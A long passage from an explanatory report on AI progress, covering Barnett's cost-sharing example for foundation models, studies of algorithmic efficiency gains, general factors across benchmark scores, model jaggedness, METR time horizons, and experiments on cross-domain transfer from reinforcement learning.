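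The comparison with firms also gives a reason to expect AI services to merge. Economists expect large firms where a big fixed cost can be spread over many customers, as with a railway line, and training a foundation model is a cost of this kind. A company that enters a new trade has to hire and manage more people, whereas a model already trained on some law and medicine can serve lawyers and doctors at once. Services should therefore merge more when their tasks share more of their costs.

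### Barnett's trillion-dollar example

In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett concluded that Drexler's account had left out foundation models. Drexler had published his report shortly before the language model GPT-2 came out, and only months after fine-tuning became popular for language models. The report gave Barnett the impression, which Drexler may not have intended, that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task, starting with the cheapest.

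Barnett used a hypothetical example to show what was wrong with this view. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task, such as translation, stacking boxes or driving. If every task needs its own model, 100 tasks cost $100 trillion. Now suppose that $999 billion of the first trillion pays for general abilities that every task can use, and only $1 billion pays for adapting them to the task. The 100 tasks then cost $999 billion plus 100 times $1 billion, or $1.099 trillion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but the other 99 together cost $99 billion.

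The result depends heavily on the split. If s is the shared fraction of the first trillion and n is the number of tasks, then:

Total cost in trillions of dollars = s + n(1 − s)

The table applies this to 100 tasks. The last column assumes society spends $1 trillion a year, so the first task always takes one year.

| Shared part of the first $1 trillion | Cost of 100 tasks | Part of the total spent on individual tasks | Time from the first task to the last |
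|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 trillion | 100% | 99 years |
| 50% | $50.5 trillion | 99% | 49.5 years |
| 90% | $10.9 trillion | 92% | 9.9 years |
| 99% | $1.99 trillion | 50% | about 1 year |
| 99.9% | $1.099 trillion | 9% | about 36 days |

A shared fraction of 90% cuts the total cost by almost nine tenths, but 92% of the remaining money still goes to work on individual tasks, and automation still spreads over ten years. Someone looking at the budget would see mostly modular progress. Barnett's conclusion that nearly everything becomes possible at about the same time requires a shared fraction of 99% or more, and an even higher one with a thousand tasks.

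The real fraction surely differs between tasks. It may be very high for translation and legal research, because both depend on knowledge of language. It is probably much lower for stacking boxes, which needs suitable machines and practice with physical objects. Barnett's $1 billion also has to cover users' complementary investments, such as retraining staff, which could be the larger expense in many industries.

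The example also leaves out the income that companies earn from selling each generation of models, which they use to build the next. In its simplest form, it assumes that nobody can automate anything until developers have spent the whole $999 billion. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2. He guessed that a model that could automate almost everything would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation as one that could automate a few valuable tasks.

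He still expected specialised versions to survive, because large models are expensive to run. If a general model costs one cent per translation and a smaller version costs a tenth of a cent, a service with ten billion requests a year would save $90 million by using the smaller one. A service with a million requests would save only $9,000, which is unlikely to cover the cost of making the smaller version. Work that needs very broad abilities, such as running a company, might justify the full model at almost any price. The small versions would still descend from a few large models and inherit many of their strengths and flaws. Users would see many separate services, much as Drexler predicted, but much of the progress in those services would come from the same few large models.

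Drexler had foreseen some of this. He argued in his report that a translation service could use broad knowledge of the world and still only translate, and that learning centrally from many users' experience would spread the cost of development.

Drexler's forecast that AI would speed up AI research has also come true. The AI evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's AI research to AI. Tadepalli (2026) put the figure below half in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argued that when researchers become more productive, their company also has reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that this extra power accounts for much of the acceleration. People still direct this research, as Drexler expected, but their main AI assistant is Claude, a general-purpose model.

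### How lumpy has progress been?

Developers can improve a model by using more computing power or by using it more efficiently. Economists and forecasters call the second method algorithmic progress and usually measure it by how much less computation a model needs to reach the same performance. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, although some of them were among the best in the world.

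An earlier estimate from outside the company is broadly consistent with this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training computation, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods. k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about six, so each year developers needed roughly one sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same score.

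The figure is very uncertain. The three families gave different values of k, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues also found that the best models gained about 0.55 points a year. Better algorithms alone would have supplied about 0.3 points of that, a little over half, but the range is 0.1 to 0.5, or between a fifth and nine tenths of the total.

These numbers don't show whether progress was lumpy, since a sixfold gain could come from one big idea or from twenty improvements of 9.4% each. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which it was for language models between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less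 than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older type of network, while the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold.

The older network was an LSTM, which reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. Transformers can access all the earlier words directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. They estimated a 77-fold gain at the scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared, and extended the trend to 2023. They also calculated the benefit of a 2022 finding known as Chinchilla, which corrected earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues on how to divide computation between a larger model and more training text.

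| Change | Estimated gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. The shares use logarithms, so that if two tenfold gains produce a hundredfold gain, each counts as half.

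This is lumpier than Hanson's general rule would suggest, and the lumps were improvements to a method that many applications share.

AI Impacts measured jumps in years of normal progress, so whether the transformer counts as one depends on what rate is considered normal. Efficiency in this study grew about 2.1-fold a year on average. At that rate, the transformer's 77-fold gain equaled about six years of progress, which makes it a large but fairly ordinary advance. But that average includes the transformer itself. The other changes improved efficiency by only about 23% a year, and at that rate the same gain equaled about 21 years, which makes the transformer one of the rare exceptions.

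There are good reasons to think 72% is too high. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. The experiments also did not cover improvements in training data. But the two largest changes still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the key trend by 25% in either direction.

Those improvements may have been large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published training recipes from different years with public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers were drawing on much more of the web and training separate programs to select the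 most useful pages. Adding a 12-fold gain from data to the other changes in the table would lower the transformer's share to about 55%. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different tests and amounts of computation.

Patel and Han also used small models, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large ones. They also think their 3.7-fold figure understates the value of work on model design. Training often breaks down as models grow, and many small design changes are meant to prevent this. Such a change may save no computation in a small experiment but still make a large model possible. This fits Hanson's point that big ideas need many small ones to work.

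The next large advance after 2023 seems to have been reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities had improved almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as before, but their method often detected accelerations in artificial data that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

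The speed-up may not have reached every company at once. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. He suggests both may have gained from the same advance at different times. If so, one large idea gave OpenAI a temporary lead before Anthropic caught up. Yudkowsky's view allows for such an idea, but the outcome is closer to what Hanson expected.

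Reasoning models cannot directly explain a newer acceleration, which appeared in pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well OpenAI's models predicted a fixed set of the company's own code at that stage. The models' errors have fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025. More computation, better data and better algorithms could all contribute to this, so it is not yet evidence of another single large advance.

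The size of these jumps is also hard to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no scale of AI ability on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. A model might gain ten points on a test because it improved a lot, or because it improved slightly and many questions were of similar difficulty. Computation saved is a more concrete measure, since engineers can count operations, but it still depends on the test and the older model used for comparison.

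### Why large models gained the most

The transformer's advantage grows with scale, which gave developers a reason to pool their computing power in a few large models rather than build the separate services Drexler pictured. This reason applies even apart from the fixed costs in Barnett's example. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who used about 10¹⁶ operations per training run gained perhaps 20-fold from better algorithms, compared with more than 3,000-fold at the scale of 2023. If every task had needed its own small model, developers would have missed most of this progress.

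Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with another made-up example, about a "mixture of experts", a network that activates only some of its parts for each piece of text. This design might make a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A company that tested it only on small models could easily reject it.

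Researchers do not fully agree on the size of this effect. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and found that methods whose advantage grew with scale made a negligible contribution. It fitted statistical models to existing results, whereas Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments. Such experiments are better at separating the effects of algorithms and computing power, which improved together over the period, but theirs were small.

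Even if the effect is large, it may partly reflect what developers chose to look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large models, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large models because their companies already planned to build them. If computing power had stopped growing in 2017, the same researchers might have put more effort into small models and found improvements that nobody has yet looked for.

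## Are models that do well on one kind of task better at the rest?

Models that lead in one subject, such as law, usually lead in others, such as algebra and programming, as we would expect if AI progresses as a whole. Correlations between benchmarks are high and almost always positive. But scores can rise together for several reasons, only some of which involve progress in one subject carrying over to another. A model that outperforms others at everything can also still be much better at some tasks than at others.

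### From a table of scores to a general factor

Benchmark results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The correlation between two columns measures how closely models' scores on one benchmark track their scores on the other. It is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do badly on the other. When all the correlations are positive, a single number per model can summarise much of the table. This number is the model's score on a statistical dimension called a general factor.

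One common way to find it is principal component analysis, which calculates the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. This sum is called the first principal component. Factor analysis is similar but counts only the variation that benchmarks share.

The size of the first component depends on the correlations. Rescale k benchmarks so that each has a variance of 1 (variance is a standard measure of spread), which makes the total variance k. If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation, r, the first component weights them all equally. Its variance is then 1, plus r for each of the other k − 1 benchmarks, so its share of the total is:

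Share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For 12 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79, the formula gives about 81%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79.4% for 12 real benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79. The figures differ slightly because that average uses rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models.

If benchmarks are completely unrelated, the formula gives the first component a baseline share of 1/k, which is 8% for 12 benchmarks but 25% for four. A share of 60% is therefore more impressive for a long list of benchmarks than for a short one.

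### One large dimension and some smaller ones

Zhu used a July 2026 copy of a public leaderboard on which one company, Artificial Analysis, runs every test itself. The data covered 421 model configurations. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning, so the same model can appear several times. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

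Eight of the benchmarks test things like scientific knowledge, research coding and reading long documents. The other four, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks, imitate paid work or tasks with several steps, such as handling a bank customer's request. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure a separate ability.

Zhu decided how many factors the data supported by comparing each component's variance with the variance it would have in random tables of the same size. The first component had a variance of 9.53, far above its threshold of 1.79, but the second had 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By this rule there was only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one. Models that were good at graduate-level science questions were usually good at banking tasks too.

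Release date explained about half of the variation in this factor, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Zhu then removed the time trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The main factor's share of the variation the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. (This measure uses three factors, so it is not comparable with the 79.4% above.) The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. But the central estimate still showed a large general factor, so models that were unusually good for their release date on one benchmark still tended to be unusually good on others.

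A model's average score left out some useful information, though. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. With linear methods, which fitted the data best, a model's average score explained 77% of the variation in the economic benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, and three factors also helped to predict seven of the eight other benchmarks. With methods based on decision trees, however, the simple average did better.

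Zhu's two tests lead to different conclusions about how many abilities the benchmarks measure. The first checks whether a second dimension stands out from random noise, which is hard to show with 96 configurations. The second checks whether extra dimensions improve predictions. The average score predicts most of the separate scores well, but someone choosing between two models with the same average should still look at the separate scores.

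*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found much the same thing in 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark was closely related to it. The confirmation is only partly independent, because the scores came from the same leaderboard.

Both analyses also left out the leaderboard's benchmark for understanding images. Zhu dropped it because too few models had scores. The general factor in these studies therefore reflects work with text and code, and it may look stronger than it would across a wider range of tasks.

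### How much of it is size?

Scores also rise together because some models are larger than others. Kearns (2025) examined this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 19 sets of questions from a public leaderboard, including logic puzzles, questions about sports, and tracking objects as people swap them. The correlation between scores on two sets averaged 0.64, but ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 depending on the pair.

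Kearns fitted a curve that predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, then subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. The differences show which models are good for their size. Their average correlation between tests was 0.48, and a few pairs of tests now had slightly negative correlations. By the formula above, this would lower the first component's share for 19 tests from about 66% to about 51%.

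Model size therefore explains part of the general factor, but abilities remain moderately correlated after correcting for it. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text. Correcting for those differences as well might reduce the correlation further.

Kearns also argued that a better statistical model removes the dominant factor. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. When Kearns rescaled the scores and added model size to the analysis, two factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Rescaling alone gave 41% and 37%, so the split seems to come from the rescaling. The size of a dominant factor therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices.

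### Did reasoning models break up the general factor?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor has changed over time. The main comparison used four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Number of models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
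| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that developers at first made models better at everything by making them larger. Reasoning models then arrived in late 2024 and improved mainly on problems where a long search for the answer helps. This would have weakened the link between, for example, performance on mathematics and on general knowledge.

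This explanation is plausible, but the last period contains only four models. With random scores for four models on four benchmarks, the first component would usually explain more than half of the variance, so a share of 64% could easily be due to chance. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. The first fall, from 92% to 80%, also came before the reasoning models. When Krakauer instead added models one by one and analysed all of them together, the share fell only from a peak of 95.5% in early 2024 to 93.3% at the end.

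The models in a late group may also resemble one another more than those in a mixed group. If all four get nearly full marks in school arithmetic, the remaining differences in their scores may be mostly luck, and luck on one test does not predict luck on another. Correlations would then fall even if nothing had changed inside the models.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component and looked at the correlations that remained among five benchmarks. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer treats this as evidence of specialisation hidden under the general factor, but much of the negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. Removing what a model's scores have in common leaves remainders that must roughly balance out, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. For five equally correlated benchmarks, the remaining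 correlations are exactly −1/4 even if no ability comes at the expense of another.

This study's better evidence is that the general factor is not just a result of models improving over time. After Krakauer removed the trend in release dates from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive.

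### Spearman against Thomson

Psychologists have argued for over a century about what such a factor means. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, causes this pattern. As Krakauer explains, the correlations are well established, but many researchers reject Spearman's explanation that they have a single cause.

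Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative in 1916, in which the mind has many small, independent abilities and each test uses a large sample of them. Two tests then share many abilities, so their scores are correlated even though no single ability is general.

For example, if there were 1,000 equally important abilities and each test used a random 790 of them, any two tests would share about 624 on average. The correlation between two tests would be the number of abilities they share divided by the number each one uses, 624/790, or 0.79. Across twelve such tests, the first component would account for about 81% of the variance. A single cause could produce the same result, so the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

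Thomson's account is close to Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many separate tools, but it allows progress on one task to carry over to others without a single general ability. If practice for one test improves some of the 790 abilities it uses, performance will improve on every other test that uses those abilities.

Scores in different subjects can also be correlated without any transfer. If one company spends $10 million on training data for each of 12 subjects and a rival spends $1 million on each, the first company's model will probably do better in all 12, even if nothing a model learns in one subject helps in another. If the first company then moved its law budget to mathematics, its model would get better at mathematics and worse at law.

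Something like this surely happens in AI. Developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, and they work on many of them at once. Krakauer points out that human testing has no equivalent, because nobody designs the test-takers to do well. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A developer who selects better pages will often get better pages on law, medicine and programming at the same time. Extra computing power also helps with every subject.

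Each of these explanations probably accounts for some of the correlation. Controlling for model size or release date cannot fully separate them, because developers tend to improve their data, methods and computing power at the same time. To find out, researchers can train a model on one subject, change nothing else, and test it on the others.

A company choosing between existing models can use the general factor without knowing its cause, but a health ministry needs to know the cause before using the factor to decide whether to wait for a better general model.

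### Better at everything, but still uneven

A model can be better at some tasks than at others even when there is a strong general factor. Correlations depend on how models score relative to one another, not on the average score on each test. If every model scored 50 points lower on pictures than on text, the correlation between the two could still be perfect.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should measure this unevenness and publish profiles of it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It has 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, with small changes within each family, such as different names or a different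 layout.

The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure of reliability, the estimated chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. On this measure, the top five averaged 85.8%.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning did little to help on vision questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its reliability fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions. Presumably a model that has missed an object in an image, such as a partly hidden mug, cannot correct its count by reasoning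 for longer.

The 73% figure for visual perception partly reflects the choice of questions, since 58% of them came with images. The researchers also chose questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong, so the exam is a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. Another AI model sorted the errors by cause and could have misclassified some, although a second model gave nearly the same figure for visual perception.

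The same exam also contains a strong general factor. The table gives the reliability of seven of the 18 models.

| Model | Mathematical and symbolic questions | Vision questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.8% | 42.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.3% | 26.1% |
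| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46.5% | 4.1% |

All 18 models did worse on vision than on mathematics, but those that did well on mathematics mostly did well on vision too. The rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.9. In one exception, Gemini 4 Hydrogen beat Claude Fable 5.2 by ten points on mathematics but lost by more than 14 on vision, so a buyer who looked only at text scores would have picked the weaker model for reading photographs.

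People have a different pattern of strengths from models. On a larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic questions, at 76%. The kinds of question that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories. This helps explain why AI seems so uneven. A person who can solve difficult logic problems can almost certainly count mugs, so people expect the same of a model.

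Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar gap with puzzles adapted from psychology. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to open a box that must be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 on a version with only images, and 0.989 when the researchers added text describing the same boxes, with no new information. They conclude that models have trouble manipulating information they already have, but trouble reading the images would explain the result at least as well.

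Even within vision, different models lead on different abilities. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities, and GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them, while Qwen-3.8-Max led in five. Visual tasks can also require more than perception. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual intuition, 53% of failures came from misreading what was visible, 41% from failing to infer something hidden (such as an object behind an obstacle or a person's motive), and only 5% from errors of abstract reasoning.

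### Different levels, similar rates

An ability can be far behind the others and still improve just as fast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) separates how advanced an ability is from how fast it is improving by estimating time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR had first measured time horizons for software and research tasks. It then made rough estimates for other fields, using published scores from nine other benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software.

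| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | measured differently | about 20 months |

Models had much shorter time horizons on computer use than in other fields, but those horizons were growing about as fast. If one field's time horizon is 50 times as long as another's and both double every four months, the gap stays at a factor of 50. The field that is behind then needs between five and six doublings, or almost two years, to reach the other's current level, which agrees with METR's own estimate of the delay.

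Self-driving also improved more slowly. Over 20 months, a field that doubles every four months improves 32-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months improves twofold. Differences in rate are therefore stronger evidence against common progress than differences in level, because they widen the gaps between fields.

METR found steady exponential growth in every field it examined, but each of these fields had a benchmark that was cheap to run and easy to score. Developers can also use the tasks in such benchmarks for reinforcement learning. The study included little of what managers and nurses do, although these are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Several of the benchmarks lacked measurements of how long people take to do the tasks, so METR estimated those times.

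Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing seem more trustworthy than estimates of the horizons themselves. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% interval ran from under two hours to more than 20. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR tested were unusually fast or slow.

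In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

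These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning has helped most where a program can mark the answers. They do not show how fast judgement is improving. To measure that, METR would need to give the same tasks to several generations of models and find graders who agree on what a good answer is.

### Why a better model can still be uneven

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to describe how an AI can be excellent on one question and confidently wrong on a similar one. All possible questions lie along a line, and the correct answers form a jagged curve above it. The AI has the correct answers at scattered points and makes the best possible estimates in between.

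The curve follows a random path known as Brownian motion. If two known points are a distance L apart, the uncertainty of a guess at distance x from the first one is proportional to:

x(L − x) / L

The uncertainty is zero at the known points and greatest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length, L/4. If the model knows the answers at 0, 10 and 11, the uncertainty is 2.5 at 5 but 0.25 at 10.5, even though the second question may look no easier to the user.

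In Gans's model, the known points are scattered at random, so some gaps are much wider than others. Doubling the number of known points halves the average gap and the average uncertainty. But the gaps remain just as uneven in proportion, because random points still cluster. An AI model can therefore improve across the whole line and still have weak spots. Real questions do not lie on a line, however, and developers do not add knowledge at random. They can look for the widest gaps and fill those first.

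Users usually know a system's average quality but not where its gaps are. The paper *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* shows that an organisation will do worse than the benchmark suggests exactly when it relies most on the tasks that the system handles worst. For example, if a model gets 95% of text questions and 60% of image questions right, it scores 91.5% on a benchmark in which nine out of ten questions are text. If an insurer used it mainly to assess photographs of damaged cars, with four image questions for every text question, the model would get only 67% right.

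## Does training a model on one subject improve it at others?

Training experiments can show directly whether progress in one subject carries over to another, which correlations between benchmarks cannot. Researchers start with a base model, one that has only been pretrained, and train several copies of it, each on a single subject. They then test every copy on every subject and compare its scores with the base model's. If the copy trained on mathematics writes better programs than the base model, the mathematics training caused the improvement.

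Most recent experiments of this kind use reinforcement learning on subjects where a program can check the answers. Nearly all of them use open models (ones anyone can download and retrain) with 3 to 35 billion parameters, usually from Alibaba's Qwen family.

### Some subjects gain much more than others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected 3,000 problems in each of six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation (working out what a program will do without running it). They trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on each subject separately. The models often improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects, but hardly improved at logic, simulation or tables unless they trained on them directly.

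Their explanation is that Qwen had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so practice at almost any kind of reasoning could bring out what it already knew, but it had seen few logic puzzles and had to learn to solve them. This is plausible, but they did not vary the pretraining data, so they have not tested it. Even in mathematics and programming, training on other subjects raised scores much more on easy tests than on hard ones.

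In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in a smaller Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 5,000 problems in each of four subjects. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added to each test.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
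| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Logic training helped with mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training helped far less with logic. The results vary so much by subject that a reader could conclude from the first column alone that all reasoning is one skill, or from the last alone that every subject is separate.

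Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, found that training a model with 3 billion parameters on one subject could greatly affect its performance in others. Their software generates unlimited problems of over 100 types and marks the answers. Training on algorithmic tasks, which involve following or finding a procedure, raised accuracy in algebra from 24% to 53% and in geometry from 1% to 23%. But training on algebra or games slightly lowered scores on ARC, which tests the ability to find the rule behind a visual pattern.

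Transfer also occurs between tasks with several steps. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands. Its predictions also improved by 11.5 points for software engineering, 11.8 for web search and 5 for calls to other programs. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) compared six social tasks and found the largest transfer between two price-haggling games. Training on one raised the score in the other from 0.174 to 0.491. Training on a calendar task made the same model worse at haggling and at job interviews.

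### Learning a subject or learning how to answer

A base model can fail a test on material it has learned. Because it was trained to continue text, it may ramble, stop early or put its answer somewhere the grading program doesn't check. Reinforcement learning in any subject can correct these problems, and scores then rise in other subjects too.

In several results, at least part of the improvement seems to come from learning to give usable answers. The science test used by Yang and colleagues gives four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%, but the base model started at around 10%. Some of its early improvement must have come from giving usable answers. In the experiments by Stojanovski and colleagues, training on games nearly doubled the algebra score, from 24% to 46%. In a separate test, similar training raised accuracy on an unfamiliar game from zero to only 3%, so the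 model mainly learned something other than how to play games.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, a base model and a version that its developers had already taught to follow instructions. They used one set of general mathematics problems and another based on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The base model's average score on logic puzzles rose from 9% to 24% after training on the general problems and to 21% after training on the number game.

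Much of this gain came from one test, in which the player uses clues to fill in a grid. Mathematics training raised the base model's score from 0.3% to about 21%. But the version that already followed instructions scored 31.5% before mathematics training and slightly less afterwards. Training on code, which has no obvious connection with the puzzles, raised the base model to 31.2%. It seems that the base model could already solve many of these puzzles but did not answer them properly. Both versions improved on the other puzzle test, about people who always lie or always tell the truth, which is better evidence that some reasoning skill carried over.

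The same caution applies to losses. Li and colleagues found that the base model's average score in programming fell from 67% to 61% after training on the general problems and to 30% after training on the number game. But after the general problems, its score on one programming test rose from 70% to 82%, while its score on the other fell from 65% to 39%. A real loss of programming skill would probably have lowered both. They also found that scores could drop sharply when test questions were laid out differently from those used in training.

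Users are still worse off when a model is capable of answering a question but does not give the answer in a usable form. A developer can fix that with a little more training, but if the model has lost the underlying skill, the developer may have to train the model in it again.

### Reward against imitation

Developers can also teach a model mathematics by having it imitate worked solutions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with reinforcement learning, using two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model trained on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table shows the average score on four tests of each kind.

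| Kind of test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, health care) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense and spotting false answers | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both methods taught mathematics, but imitation cut the average score on the last group of tests by more than half, a loss researchers call forgetting. Huan and colleagues found the same tendency in a survey of more than 20 other models.

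A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so the model changes little. Imitation trains it to reproduce someone else's writing word by word. Huan and colleagues measured how far each copy's word choices had moved from the original model's, and the copy trained by imitation had moved much further.

On this explanation, imitation should do less damage if the model imitates itself or a close relative. Two later experiments support this. *ROSS* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model further on its own mathematics answers. The model improved on all the programming and instruction tests, and plain imitation of its own correct answers worked even better on three of them. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a small model answered mathematics problems while a stronger model guided it. The gains spread to programming and science when both came from the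 same original model, but were mainly in mathematics when the stronger model was unrelated.

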